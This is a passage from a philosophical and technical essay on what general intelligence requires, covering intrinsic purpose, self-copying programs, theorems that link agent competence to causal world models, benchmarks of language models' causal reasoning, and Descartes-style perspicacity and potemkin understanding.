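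He grants that algorithms can have purposes and some autonomy, and that researchers have simulated self-producing systems on computers for decades. But he thinks no simulation will capture everything an organism can do, and that present AI systems are not even built on the right principles. He predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

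The organisational account has difficulty explaining reproductive functions. Sperm cells are surely for fertilising eggs, but fertilising eggs does nothing to keep the father alive. Defenders can reply that the self-maintaining system extends over several generations. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez object that a part is then there because of what earlier parts of the same kind did, which is Wright's account again. If they are right, the organisational account cannot attribute functions to organisms while denying them to everything that has only a history of selection, and trained networks have such a history.

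### From no purpose of its own to no intelligence

Even if Thompson and Jaeger are right that no present machine has an intrinsic purpose, it takes a further step to conclude that no present machine is intelligent. Jaeger takes that step by definition, because he includes setting and adjusting one's own goals among his seven features of general intelligence. He accepts that algorithms can reason, solve problems and do some kinds of learning, but says they cannot set goals, use common sense, handle ambiguity or find new ways to represent a problem. A machine that could only reason, solve problems and learn would still be intelligent under most definitions based on performance.

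"Setting one's own goals" also seems to change meaning during Jaeger's argument. A bacterium's goal is its own because it arises from how the bacterium maintains itself, but the bacterium never chose that goal and cannot reconsider it. A person who decides to give up law and study medicine sets a goal in a more demanding sense, which involves comparing alternatives. This is the kind of goal-setting that looks like a sign of intelligence, and a language-model agent does at least some of it when it drops one approach to a task and adopts another. Since the bacterium has an intrinsic purpose without this ability, the two are distinct, and Jaeger would need to show that the ability depends on the purpose.

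One possible reason is that an organism with something to lose can tell what is relevant. Jaeger says that organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and most problems have no clear definition, while an algorithm lives in a small world of well-defined data. A creature that must eat has a basis for noticing berries and ignoring pebbles. On this view, a system with nothing at stake could not tell what is relevant unless someone had defined the problem for it.

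This is a claim about what machines will be unable to do, so their performance counts as evidence. An agent that receives a vague complaint about a slow website may have to choose which of a thousand files to read, guess what the user would count as fixed, and decide when to stop. Agents sometimes choose badly, but they can make these choices. Jaeger could answer that they picked up their sense of relevance from human writing, and that people acquired it by living. That may be true, but a sense of relevance learned from others can still guide intelligent work. Much human work is like this too. A mathematician who studies prime numbers relies on other people's sense of which problems are interesting, and the resulting proofs don't help keep the mathematician's cells alive.

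Intelligence has so far occurred only in living things because evolution produced every intelligent creature, and evolution works only on things that survive and reproduce. This explains why intelligent creatures have purposes of their own, but it is no reason to think that anything intelligent must have them. The argument from self-maintenance is stronger on other questions, such as whether a machine has interests that people could harm.

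### Purposes from random code

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who leads a research group at Google, rejects the claim that purposes need living matter. In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* (Crockett, 2025), he says that life is a matter of function. Unlike a rock, which is still a rock when cut in half, a halved kidney no longer works. Different materials can also perform the same function, as in insect and bird wings. He concludes that a computer could support life, which he defines as computation that can grow, heal and copy itself.

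The harder question is how functions could begin where none exist. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on this, which started with a "primordial soup" of 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes were instructions, which could move a pointer, change or copy a byte, or repeat a step. In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into one string, ran it for a limited time, and cut it in half again, without scoring or rewarding any program. Because the instructions and the data were in the same string, programs could rewrite themselves and each other.

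The researchers looked for programs that copied themselves over their partners. These are hard to recognise directly, so they measured what they call high-order entropy, which for a string of n bytes is

H − K/n.

- H is the Shannon entropy of the individual bytes, the average number of bits needed to record each byte if one knows only how common each value is.
- K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole string, which the researchers estimated with a file-compression program.

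For random bytes, H is 8 and K/n is also about 8, so the result is close to zero. If the soup consists of copies of one program in which 16 byte values are equally common, H is 4 and K/n is tiny, so the result is close to 4. A sudden rise therefore shows that copies have taken over.

Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. The programs had a small chance of mutating, but takeovers were about as common without mutation. Only 3 in 1,000 runs of 128 epochs produced a takeover, so the copiers were rarely present from the start. Whether copying emerges evidently depends on how easy the programming language makes it. Copiers also arose in some other languages, but none appeared in SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, even after billions of executions. Copiers that the researchers wrote by hand in SUBLEQ spread easily, but the shortest they managed to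 write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs interact and modify themselves. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, revises that conclusion. The researchers built a detector that recognises a copier before it spreads. The soup of interacting programs produced its first copier after about 5 million programs on average, while drawing completely random programs took 29 million. But when the researchers drew half of the bytes from the instructions, it took only 450,000, and a further small adjustment reduced this to 94,000. Random drawing therefore produces copiers faster than interaction does, provided that someone picks a favourable mix of bytes. Interaction allows a copier to take over, since a copier that never meets another program has nothing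 to copy itself onto.

Agüera y Arcas describes the result as purpose emerging from purposeless code, because whatever has the purpose of propagating itself will persist. The selection account supports part of this. The first copier is like the network of lucky numbers in that none of its parts are there because of what they do. Its descendants' copying instructions are there because earlier programs copied themselves, so those instructions have a function. On this account, function begins only with the takeover, and no designer has to intend it.

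Copying is not enough to count as having a goal, however. A copier runs the same steps whatever happens. It would go on copying even if this began to destroy its descendants, and it cannot search for another method when something blocks it. Fires also spread by producing more fire, and nobody credits them with a purpose. Unlike fires, copiers pass on detailed variations that selection can act on, so they can evolve goals, but they do not have any yet.

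The programs in the soup also fall short of Jaeger's standard, because the experimenters supply the memory, the processor and the rules, and the programs never have to build or repair any of these. A bacterium does not make the laws of chemistry either, but it does make the molecules that read its DNA, and the programs make nothing equivalent.

The experiment also has little bearing on language models, which do not survive by copying themselves. For these, Agüera y Arcas relies on a definition of intelligence, which he described to Crockett as the ability to model and predict the world, oneself and others so as to do better and persist through time. He thinks today's AI systems clearly meet a functional definition of this kind. They do model and predict, but a chatbot does not answer questions in order to persist. If persisting is essential to intelligence, his definition is close to Thompson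 and Jaeger's view; if it isn't, he is defining intelligence by performance, and the origin of a system's purposes is irrelevant.

Before a 2025 talk by Agüera y Arcas, the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, published an essay complaining that some critics think nothing a model does could make it intelligent. Jaeger comes close to this position. The complaint is fair against critics who give no reason, but Jaeger gives one, and Block's lookup table shows that behaviour alone may not settle whether a system is intelligent.

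### Levin's graded view

The biologist Michael Levin doubts that a line can be drawn between things with purposes and things without them. Cells can build a normal body even when they start from an abnormal arrangement. If experimenters scramble the face of a tadpole, its features move to roughly the right places as it becomes a frog. Evolution led from simple chemistry to people through many intermediate forms, and engineers can now combine living and artificial parts in any proportion. Levin therefore treats goals and intelligence as matters of degree, and holds that very simple systems can have them.

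Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for goals in sorting algorithms, which are short, transparent programs that put numbers in order. They define a goal as an end state that a system can reach, at least to some extent, despite various obstacles, and intelligence as some competence at reaching such goals. Normally one program controls the whole list, but Zhang and colleagues let each number follow its own rule, such as "swap with the neighbour on your left if it is larger". They also made some numbers "frozen", so that they failed to move when the rule required it.

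These lists sorted themselves and handled frozen numbers better than the ordinary programs did. The researchers also report behaviour that was not explicitly coded. The lists sometimes became temporarily less ordered before becoming more ordered, which the researchers call delayed gratification and interpret as a way around defects. When some numbers in a list followed one sorting rule and the rest followed another, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster.

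The measure called "delayed gratification" cannot show an ability to accept a loss for the sake of a later gain, because local swaps can produce a temporary setback without that ability. In the list 2, 4, 1, 3, one number is smaller than the number on its left. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 2, 1, 4, 3, which has two such numbers. Two more swaps give 1, 2, 3, 4. The list got worse before it got better, although it contained no defect and each swap depended only on two neighbours. The clustering is surprising, but by the researchers' own definition it would be a goal only if the list tended to restore the clusters after a disturbance.

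Wang's standards also count against this use of "intelligence", since he requires a definition to exclude ordinary sorting programs. Levin can reply that a low score is not a pass, and that calling a list slightly intelligent does no harm if everyone remembers how slight it is. This is reasonable, but the scale then needs a unit, and the obvious candidate is the range of obstacles a system can overcome to reach the same end. The sorting list can get past a frozen number, but it could not detect that someone had reversed the effect of a swap. A thermostat can deal with an open window and little else. A language-model agent can often recover when a tool breaks, a file is missing or an instruction turns out to be wrong. The agent would therefore score far above the sorting list, regardless of who gave either of them its goal.

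## Causal understanding

To recover when a tool breaks, a language-model agent has to know, or find out, what depends on what. Some researchers think nothing can be fully intelligent without this kind of knowledge. It requires a causal model, which represents those dependencies. A system can predict very well without one. For example, it can forecast storms from barometer readings without representing how air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather.

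### Seeing, doing and imagining

Suppose the air pressure in a harbour town is low on 30 per cent of days. A storm follows on 80 per cent of the low-pressure days and 10 per cent of the high-pressure days. The needle on the harbour's barometer is low exactly when the pressure is low.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about such a situation into three levels, which *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists as seeing, doing and imagining. Questions about seeing are about which things occur together. For example, if a sailor sees a low reading, the chance of a storm is 80 per cent. Anyone could learn this from a long record of readings and storms, without knowing why the two occur together.

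Questions about doing concern the effects of an intervention, a change that someone makes from outside. Suppose a child opens the barometer and forces the needle low. This does not affect the pressure, so the chance of a storm is the same as on an average day, which is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Pearl writes this as P(storm | do(needle = low)), as distinct from P(storm | needle = low), which is 0.8. The "do" means that someone has set the needle, cutting it off from its usual cause.

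Questions about imagining are counterfactual, which means they are about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, suppose the pressure was low yesterday and there was a storm. Would there have been a storm if the pressure had been high? Nobody can run that experiment, because yesterday's pressure cannot be changed.

Data from one level are generally not enough to answer questions at the next. A record of barometer readings and storms would look the same in a world where the needle controlled the weather, and in that world forcing the needle low would raise the chance of a storm to 80 per cent. To tell that world from ours, someone has to move the needle or already know something about barometers.

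Experiments don't settle counterfactual questions either. A weather machine that can set the pressure might produce storms on 80 of every 100 days when it sets the pressure low and on 10 of every 100 when it sets it high. If the 10 days that would be stormy under high pressure are all among the 80 that would be stormy under low pressure, then the chance that yesterday's storm, which came under low pressure, would have happened under high pressure too is 10 in 80, or 12.5 per cent. If those 10 are all among the 20 days that would be calm under low pressure, the chance is zero. More experiments with the machine can't show which is true, because it can't give the same day both high and low pressure.

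### From Pearl's claim to a theorem

Pearl has argued that human-level AI is impossible without causal reasoning. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind note that engineers have built agents that adapt to many tasks without being designed to learn or use causal models, which seems to challenge Pearl's claim. They ask whether such agents must have learned causal models anyway.

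In this setting, an agent makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of its environment. An experimenter intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what the intervention was. The agent must then decide well without retraining. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision.

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has no regret under any of a large class of interventions, including random mixtures of them, an observer can use the agent's decisions alone to work out the full causal model of everything that influences its utility. If the agent has a little regret, the observer gets an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may leave out some weak causal links. The only exceptions are environments whose parameters happen to balance in very special ways.

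A bet on the weather shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. A gambler wins a coin for correctly predicting a storm or a calm day without looking at the barometer. An experimenter announces that a weather machine will set the pressure low with probability q and will otherwise prevent any storm. Low pressure produces a storm with probability 0.8, so the chance of a storm is 0.8 × q. A perfect gambler switches from "calm" to "storm" when this chance passes one half, at q = 0.625. An observer who knows nothing about pressure can watch for the switch and calculate the effect of low pressure on storms as 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, even if the gambler never mentions causes. The proof uses many such switches to recover the whole model.

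*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains why to expect this result. An agent that keeps succeeding whatever someone changes must take account of the immediate causes of its success, the causes of those causes, and so on back through the environment. A gambler who had learned only that low readings go with storms would fail as soon as the child forced the needle, because he would bet on a storm and lose 69 per cent of the time.

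Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. The usual links between symptoms and risk no longer hold, and the doctor can't relearn them by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To judge the patients well from the start, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

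### Agents that can pursue many goals

A second theorem, which keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal, concerns an old dispute in robotics. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from sensing and acting without internal representation. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to show that agents that can achieve a wide range of long-term goals have a world model, whether or not anyone built one into them.

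Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, P. A world model, for their purposes, is a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a key, opening a door and then reaching a desk, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. The agent has a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ (the Greek letter delta). For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could manage. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

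|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose an action works half the time, so P = 0.5, and the agent's failure rate is 0.1. At a depth of 11 the error is at most √(0.5 / 9), or about 0.24, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. At a depth of 101 the limit falls to √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.07. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals of depth 1,001 also has an error of at most about 0.07.

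An agent can satisfy the bound without knowing that a rare event ever happens. If an event happens 1 per cent of the time, then at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 the error may be as large as 0.015, which is more than the event's probability.

The proof finds each probability by giving the agent a choice. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 per cent of a robot's pushes. The robot must make ten pushes, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: that the door will open more than k times, or that it will open k times or fewer. When k is 6, the first goal has a 65 per cent chance of success, so a perfect robot chooses it. When k is 7, the second has a 62 per cent chance, so the robot switches. An observer who sees the switch can infer that pushing works about seven times in ten. More pushes give a finer estimate, which is why greater depth means a smaller error.

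This result does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent must know which action is most likely to produce the state it wants in the next step, but not how likely. If pushing opens the door more often than pulling, the agent pushes, whether pushing works 51 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on any individual transition probability. The theorem also does not cover a thermostat, which has only an immediate goal and only one goal. A bacterium's reaction to a recent change in sugar concentration likewise gives no grounds for inferring that it has a detailed model of its surroundings.

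### What competence guarantees

Where the theorems apply, any system that can handle a wide enough range of interventions or goals must have causal knowledge, so also requiring a causal model would exclude none of these systems. Someone who defines intelligence by performance can therefore agree with Pearl that broad intelligence requires causal knowledge, without adding it as a separate criterion. The theorems also rule out the view that a machine could handle this whole range while having learned only correlations.

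The theorems guarantee different amounts of causal knowledge, however. The 2025 theorem concerns what follows an agent's own actions. If the pressure and the needle always change at the same moment, an agent can pursue every goal perfectly without knowing which of them moves the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent must know this kind of thing to meet the conditions of the 2024 theorem. Coping with changes to the environment therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

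Neither theorem extends to the level of imagining. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that knowing exactly what each action would lead to is not, in general, enough to determine what a different action would have led to on the same occasion, as the weather machine illustrates. The exception is an environment without chance, where each action has a single certain result, so knowing that result also answers the counterfactual question. Anyone who thinks that intelligence involves working out what would have happened therefore still needs a separate criterion, because no amount of success at such goals guarantees that ability.

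### Whether real agents meet the conditions

Both theorems make strong assumptions, which researchers have spent much of the past two years trying to weaken. The 2024 theorem assumed that the agent's decision could not affect its environment, which suits a gambler or a diagnostician but not a robot that moves things around. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that the result still holds when actions change the environment.

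The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent always sees the complete state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, as long as the failure rate is below one half. The result applies even to a completely blind agent, which Cifuentes acknowledges is odd, because the goals concern the true state of the world, whether or not the agent can tell that it has reached them. A blind robot could satisfy the goals about the door by wandering at random until it had made ten pushes, and it would only have to know which outcome to commit to at the start.

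People usually give agents goals that both they and the agent can check. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the proof fails, since a blind agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false, because random wandering would no longer be a good strategy. The extension advances the mathematics, but it doesn't yet show what an agent with limited sight must know to do ordinary tasks.

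Competence over a very wide range is the harder assumption to meet. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if a simple kind of agent is imperfect, no fixed failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth, because small faults accumulate. If one choice reduces an agent's chance of success to 99 per cent of the best possible, a goal that requires the same choice a hundred times reduces it to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the best possible. This suggests that a single failure rate describes a real agent poorly, though it doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum depth.

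Lu and colleagues certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, since its accuracy can vary between transitions. An online shopping agent, for example, may have a very accurate model of logging in and paying, which every purchase requires, but a very poor model of pages it never needs. The paper's error bound requires competence only at goals that depend on the transition being certified. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 11, the bound is about 0.08, compared with 0.24 in the 2025 theorem. But the tester must already know the transition's true probability to issue the certificate, so the method is better suited to auditing an agent than to learning from one.

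Nayebi considers an agent's average loss over a set of test goals instead of its worst case. If that average is small, the agent may fail completely at some goals and still have a good model on average. Nayebi also proves that when such an agent can't see everything, it needs memory to distinguish situations that look alike but lead to different outcomes. Richens and colleagues found similar results in an experiment with a simulated world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the conditions of their theorem. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

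The theorems support the conclusion that a language-model agent that reliably carries out long and varied tasks on a computer very probably has accurate information about what its commands do. But its success with files and programs is no evidence that it knows how medicines work, and nobody has tested an agent on anything close to the full range of interventions that the 2024 theorem requires.

### A model that an observer can recover

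Even an agent that meets every condition might not understand anything, because both theorems concern only its policy. A table that lists the best action for every possible history and goal would satisfy the 2025 definition of a competent agent, so an observer could extract an accurate world model from it by asking it to choose between goals. But like Block's conversational machine, the table never works anything out, so the theorem does not answer Block's argument.

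Richens and colleagues say their proof establishes that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan. They make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. This partially defends Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour does not need explicit internal representations, because information that an observer can extract through well-chosen questions is not necessarily represented explicitly.

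How much an agent's policy reveals about its environment also depends on what the agent is good at. The LessWrong post *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* considers agents that maximise a single ordinary reward. Learning such an agent's policy would give someone who knew nothing about the environment log₂(number of actions) bits of information about it per state. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description requires 1,900 separate probabilities, each with unlimited digits. A specialist's policy reveals a little about its world, and an agent must be very general before its policy reveals nearly everything. The post adds that even then, the information inside the agent may not have a form that anyone would call a world model.

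To find out whether a system uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by other researchers on a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered this representation to change the piece on a square, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when that position could never occur in a real game. This is much better evidence that the network uses the model than the fact that a model can be recovered from it, because changing the representation changed the network's predictions.

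An observer who judges an agent by its policy can also underestimate what it knows. Richens and colleagues note that an agent might know its environment well and still fail because it plans badly. Similarly, a chess player who understands a position may lose by miscounting the moves.

### Whether a system must act to learn causes

A system that only reads text may seem unable to learn about causes if records of what happens don't settle what would happen under an intervention. Sutton argued in 2025 that language models lack world models because they predict what people would say, not what would happen. Ma and Narayanan (2026) take a related view in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* but draw a more hopeful conclusion for machines.

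Ma and Narayanan define intelligence as having four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent learns about causes by acting, seeing what changes and acting again. For this it needs an environment with consistent rules, which can be digital. It also needs grounding, a link between its symbols and things outside them. They conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment, meaning a presence in physical space.

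They illustrate this with a language model that can browse the internet, keep files and write its own tools. A cooperative person sets its goals and completes checks that block automated users, but contributes no ideas. Asked to earn a certain sum by a deadline, the agent might sell small programs and fix other people's code for a fee, see which work paid best, and do more of that. It would learn something about the effects of its actions from each sale. They also allow that an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions could be intelligent, so the motivation they refer to does not have to be the system's own purpose.

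Ma and Narayanan's conclusion follows fairly easily if one accepts the four properties, since the example plausibly has all four without a body. Critics who think intelligence depends on staying alive will reject the definition. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a hard, long-lasting goal in a complicated environment, and that a digital environment could in principle provide an equally hard goal.

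The claim that causal understanding needs interaction is less convincing if it means that each system must do its own experiments. Most people know that smoking causes cancer without having run a trial. They learned it from others, and a great deal of writing reports what happened when somebody changed something. For example, "the child forced the barometer's needle down, and the day stayed fine" describes an intervention. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that language models' training text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next word can also train a model to predict the consequences of actions.

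Reading is not enough to learn how a system works when nobody has written about it. Someone who has to repair an unfamiliar machine, for example, must try things. Tests are needed to determine whether language models can do this or can only repeat causal facts they have read.

### From causal parrots to planetary orbits

In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues suggested that language models might be "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text but can't work them out. This was a reasonable suspicion about the models of that time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes the standard test, CLadder, also from 2023, which has about 10,000 problems covering all three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Each problem supplies the causal relations and numbers needed to solve it, so a model has to reason but needs no outside knowledge. Even the best models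 of the time made systematic errors on questions about interventions and counterfactuals.

A more recent study generated new questions of the CLadder type and gave them to models of different ages. According to *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from the time of the original test, got 55.5 per cent right, when guessing between yes and no would get about half. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, got 76.3 per cent in one of its settings. Its scores on different kinds of question varied widely:

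| Kind of question | Pearl's level | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether two things are correlated | Seeing | 66.6% |
| Average effect of an intervention | Doing | 94.2% |
| Bias from looking only at selected cases | Doing | 50.7% |
| Effect on those who actually had the treatment | Imagining | 82.4% |
| What would have happened, with no element of chance | Imagining | 62.2% |

*What General Intelligence Requires* describes a different pattern, in which the best models score nearly perfectly on seeing but much worse on doing and imagining. GPT-5.2 doesn't fit that pattern, since it scored far higher on the average effects of interventions than on simple correlations. The paper also reports a common view among researchers that recent gains come from better completion of causal-sounding text, and that performance falls sharply when someone renames the variables.

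*Caliper* (2026) provides some evidence that small models from 2023 and 2024 relied on familiar words to answer causal questions. Five of them averaged 61.8 per cent on questions about interventions when the questions used familiar names, but 54.2 per cent when anonymous labels replaced those names. There was no such fall on questions about seeing. However, the models were barely better than guessing even with familiar names, and the result may not hold for much stronger models.

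A physics experiment raised a similar suspicion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same general type as a language model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the orbits very accurately, and they then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on a planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. But the forces it predicted were badly wrong, and the formulas that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

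The network could apparently continue an orbit without having anything like Newton's law. Pearl's levels give reason to expect this, since the network had only observed planets and never had to predict what would happen if somebody moved one or changed its mass. Astronomers also predicted planetary positions quite well for centuries before Newton. The result does not conflict with the theorems, because the network pursued no goals and faced no interventions. It is a good reason not to infer a causal model from accurate prediction alone, but it is much weaker evidence about language-model agents, which have been trained on physics textbooks and can run their own experiments.

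### Current tests of causal reasoning

Newer tests require models to analyse data or carry out experiments. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives an agent a story, a table of data and a computer on which to analyse it. In one story, a subsidy encourages some farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, but nobody has measured it, so a simple comparison of irrigated and unirrigated fields would be misleading. The stories and data are newly generated, so models cannot answer from memory. Some questions cannot be answered from the data, and the agent must decline to answer them.

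On tasks with right or wrong answers, including decisions about whether to decline, GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 96.1 per cent over three runs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed about 81 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 68.6 per cent, but its provider's safety filters blocked some of its answers, so that figure probably understates its ability. Each run had only about 34 such tasks, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-6 Astra's result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can only repeat causal facts. Leban and colleagues also found that the results were stable when they changed only the stories and variable names.

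The most demanding of these tests, *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), makes the agent choose its own experiments. It simulates production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output has dropped. The agent can measure the system as it runs or change any of about 25 controls and observe the effect. It has 15 experiments in which to find the cause of the drop and recommend a repair. The descriptions are realistic, but the designers assign each control's causal role at random, so textbook knowledge is unreliable and a causal parrot would do badly.

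To pass, an agent must make a repair that achieves at least 90 per cent of the improvement the best repair would bring, and must give a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43 per cent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with publicly available weights passed in less than 4 per cent.

Claude Opus 5.5 found a working repair in about 36 per cent of cases, but in roughly half of those its account of the causes was not good enough. An agent can evidently fix a particular fault without correctly understanding why the fix works. This is compatible with the theorems, under which success across a great many goals or interventions, rather than a single success, implies a causal model.

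In a companion test, models answer causal questions that the experimenters have already chosen, such as which variables affect a given outcome or which treatment would help without harming a protected group. In the most structured arrangement, Claude Opus 5.5 got 94 per cent right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, got only 41 per cent in that arrangement and 77 per cent in a simpler one where it could write code. Answering a causal question and working out which question to ask therefore seem to be partly separate abilities, and a single score for "causal understanding" would hide the difference.

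Chen and colleagues traced where the investigations went wrong. In more than half of the cases, most of the models with public weights never tested a relevant control on its own. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right setting or combination. Agents had difficulty deciding what to try, but once they had tried a repair that worked, they almost always recommended it.

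The hardest faults were those with two independent causes and those that needed different treatment for different groups. GPT-6 Astra repaired 6 per cent of each kind, compared with 83 per cent of the faults that it could fix through a single control. Memory was part of the problem for some models, because the agents had to rely on their own notes and stored data between steps. A person working under the same restrictions might also struggle, so a low score on these faults doesn't by itself show that a model lacks whatever causal understanding people have.

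## Perspicacity, or seeing why an answer is right

Perspicacity, or penetrating discernment, is the ability to see why an answer is right. An agent lacks it when it finds a repair that works without knowing why, as Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes did in the experiments on greenhouses and data centres.

### Descartes on perspicacity and sagacity

Descartes's *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, an unfinished work of the 1620s (translated by Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach, 1954), sets out rules for forming true and sound judgements about any subject. In Rule 9, *Focusing the Mind*, Descartes names two principal faculties: perspicacity, the ability to intuit individual things distinctly, and sagacity, the ability to deduce one thing from another skilfully. By intuition he meant a grasp so clear and easy that it leaves no room for doubt, such as seeing that a triangle has three sides.

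Descartes compares the mind to the eyes, which see nothing clearly when we look at many objects at one glance. In Rule 9, he therefore advises dwelling on the smallest and easiest matters until one is used to seeing the truth in them. In Rule 10, he recommends developing sagacity by working through orderly things that other people have already discovered, such as weaving patterns and number games.

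A long proof needs both faculties. Each step may be obvious on its own, but by the end a reader may have forgotten how the proof began. In Rule 7, Descartes recommends running through the whole chain repeatedly until one can almost take it in at once. A reader who has only checked the steps knows that the conclusion is true but may not see why.

### Understanding why

Philosophers today usually call this "understanding why." In Duncan Pritchard's example, a small child asks why the house burned down, and a parent says the wiring was faulty. The child now knows why it burned down but doesn't understand why, because the child has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

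Alison Hills describes the difference as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reason and pick out the reason when given the conclusion. They can also do both in similar cases that nobody has explained to them. The child in Pritchard's example can repeat the parent's words but can't do much else on the list.

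For example, if two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares, where each domino covers two neighbouring squares. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, but opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and only 30 of the other. McCarthy proposed this puzzle in 1964 as a hard test for theorem-proving programs. It is hard because colour isn't part of the rules about dominoes.

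A program could also get the answer by trying every arrangement. The record of its search would be a proof, but nobody would learn from reading it why the dominoes can't cover the board. Causal knowledge wouldn't help either. There is clearly a reason for the result, but nobody can intervene to make 30 equal 32, so there is nothing for a causal model to represent.

### Abilities that a test can check

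Nobody can observe perspicacity directly, but Hills's approach suggests how to test for it. Four abilities seem especially useful, and the chessboard can illustrate all of them:

- Picking out the relevant feature. The solver brings up colour without a hint.
- Explaining. The solver says how colour rules out every arrangement, and can answer a doubter who wants to try one more.
- Transferring the idea to an altered case. Suppose only one corner is missing, and the pieces are straight blocks three squares long. The 63 squares would need 21 blocks. If one colours the diagonals in three repeating colours, each block covers one square of each colour. With a suitable choice of direction for the diagonals, the board has 22, 21 and 20 squares of the three colours, so the blocks can't cover it.
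- Noticing that a problem is badly posed. Asked which covering of the original board uses the fewest upright dominoes, the solver replies that there is no covering.

A solver could fake any one of these abilities. The chessboard puzzle is famous, so a language model may have read the explanation many times. Faking all of them at once on a new problem is harder, for the same reason that Chollet wants tests of skill acquisition to use unfamiliar tasks.

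### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. The paper argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. A student who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define the form incorrectly and write bad haikus, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a keystone. A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must understand the concept.

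A language model might make mistakes that people never make, so it could answer the keystone questions correctly without having the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, wrote a verse that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

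The main experiment covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept in three ways:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
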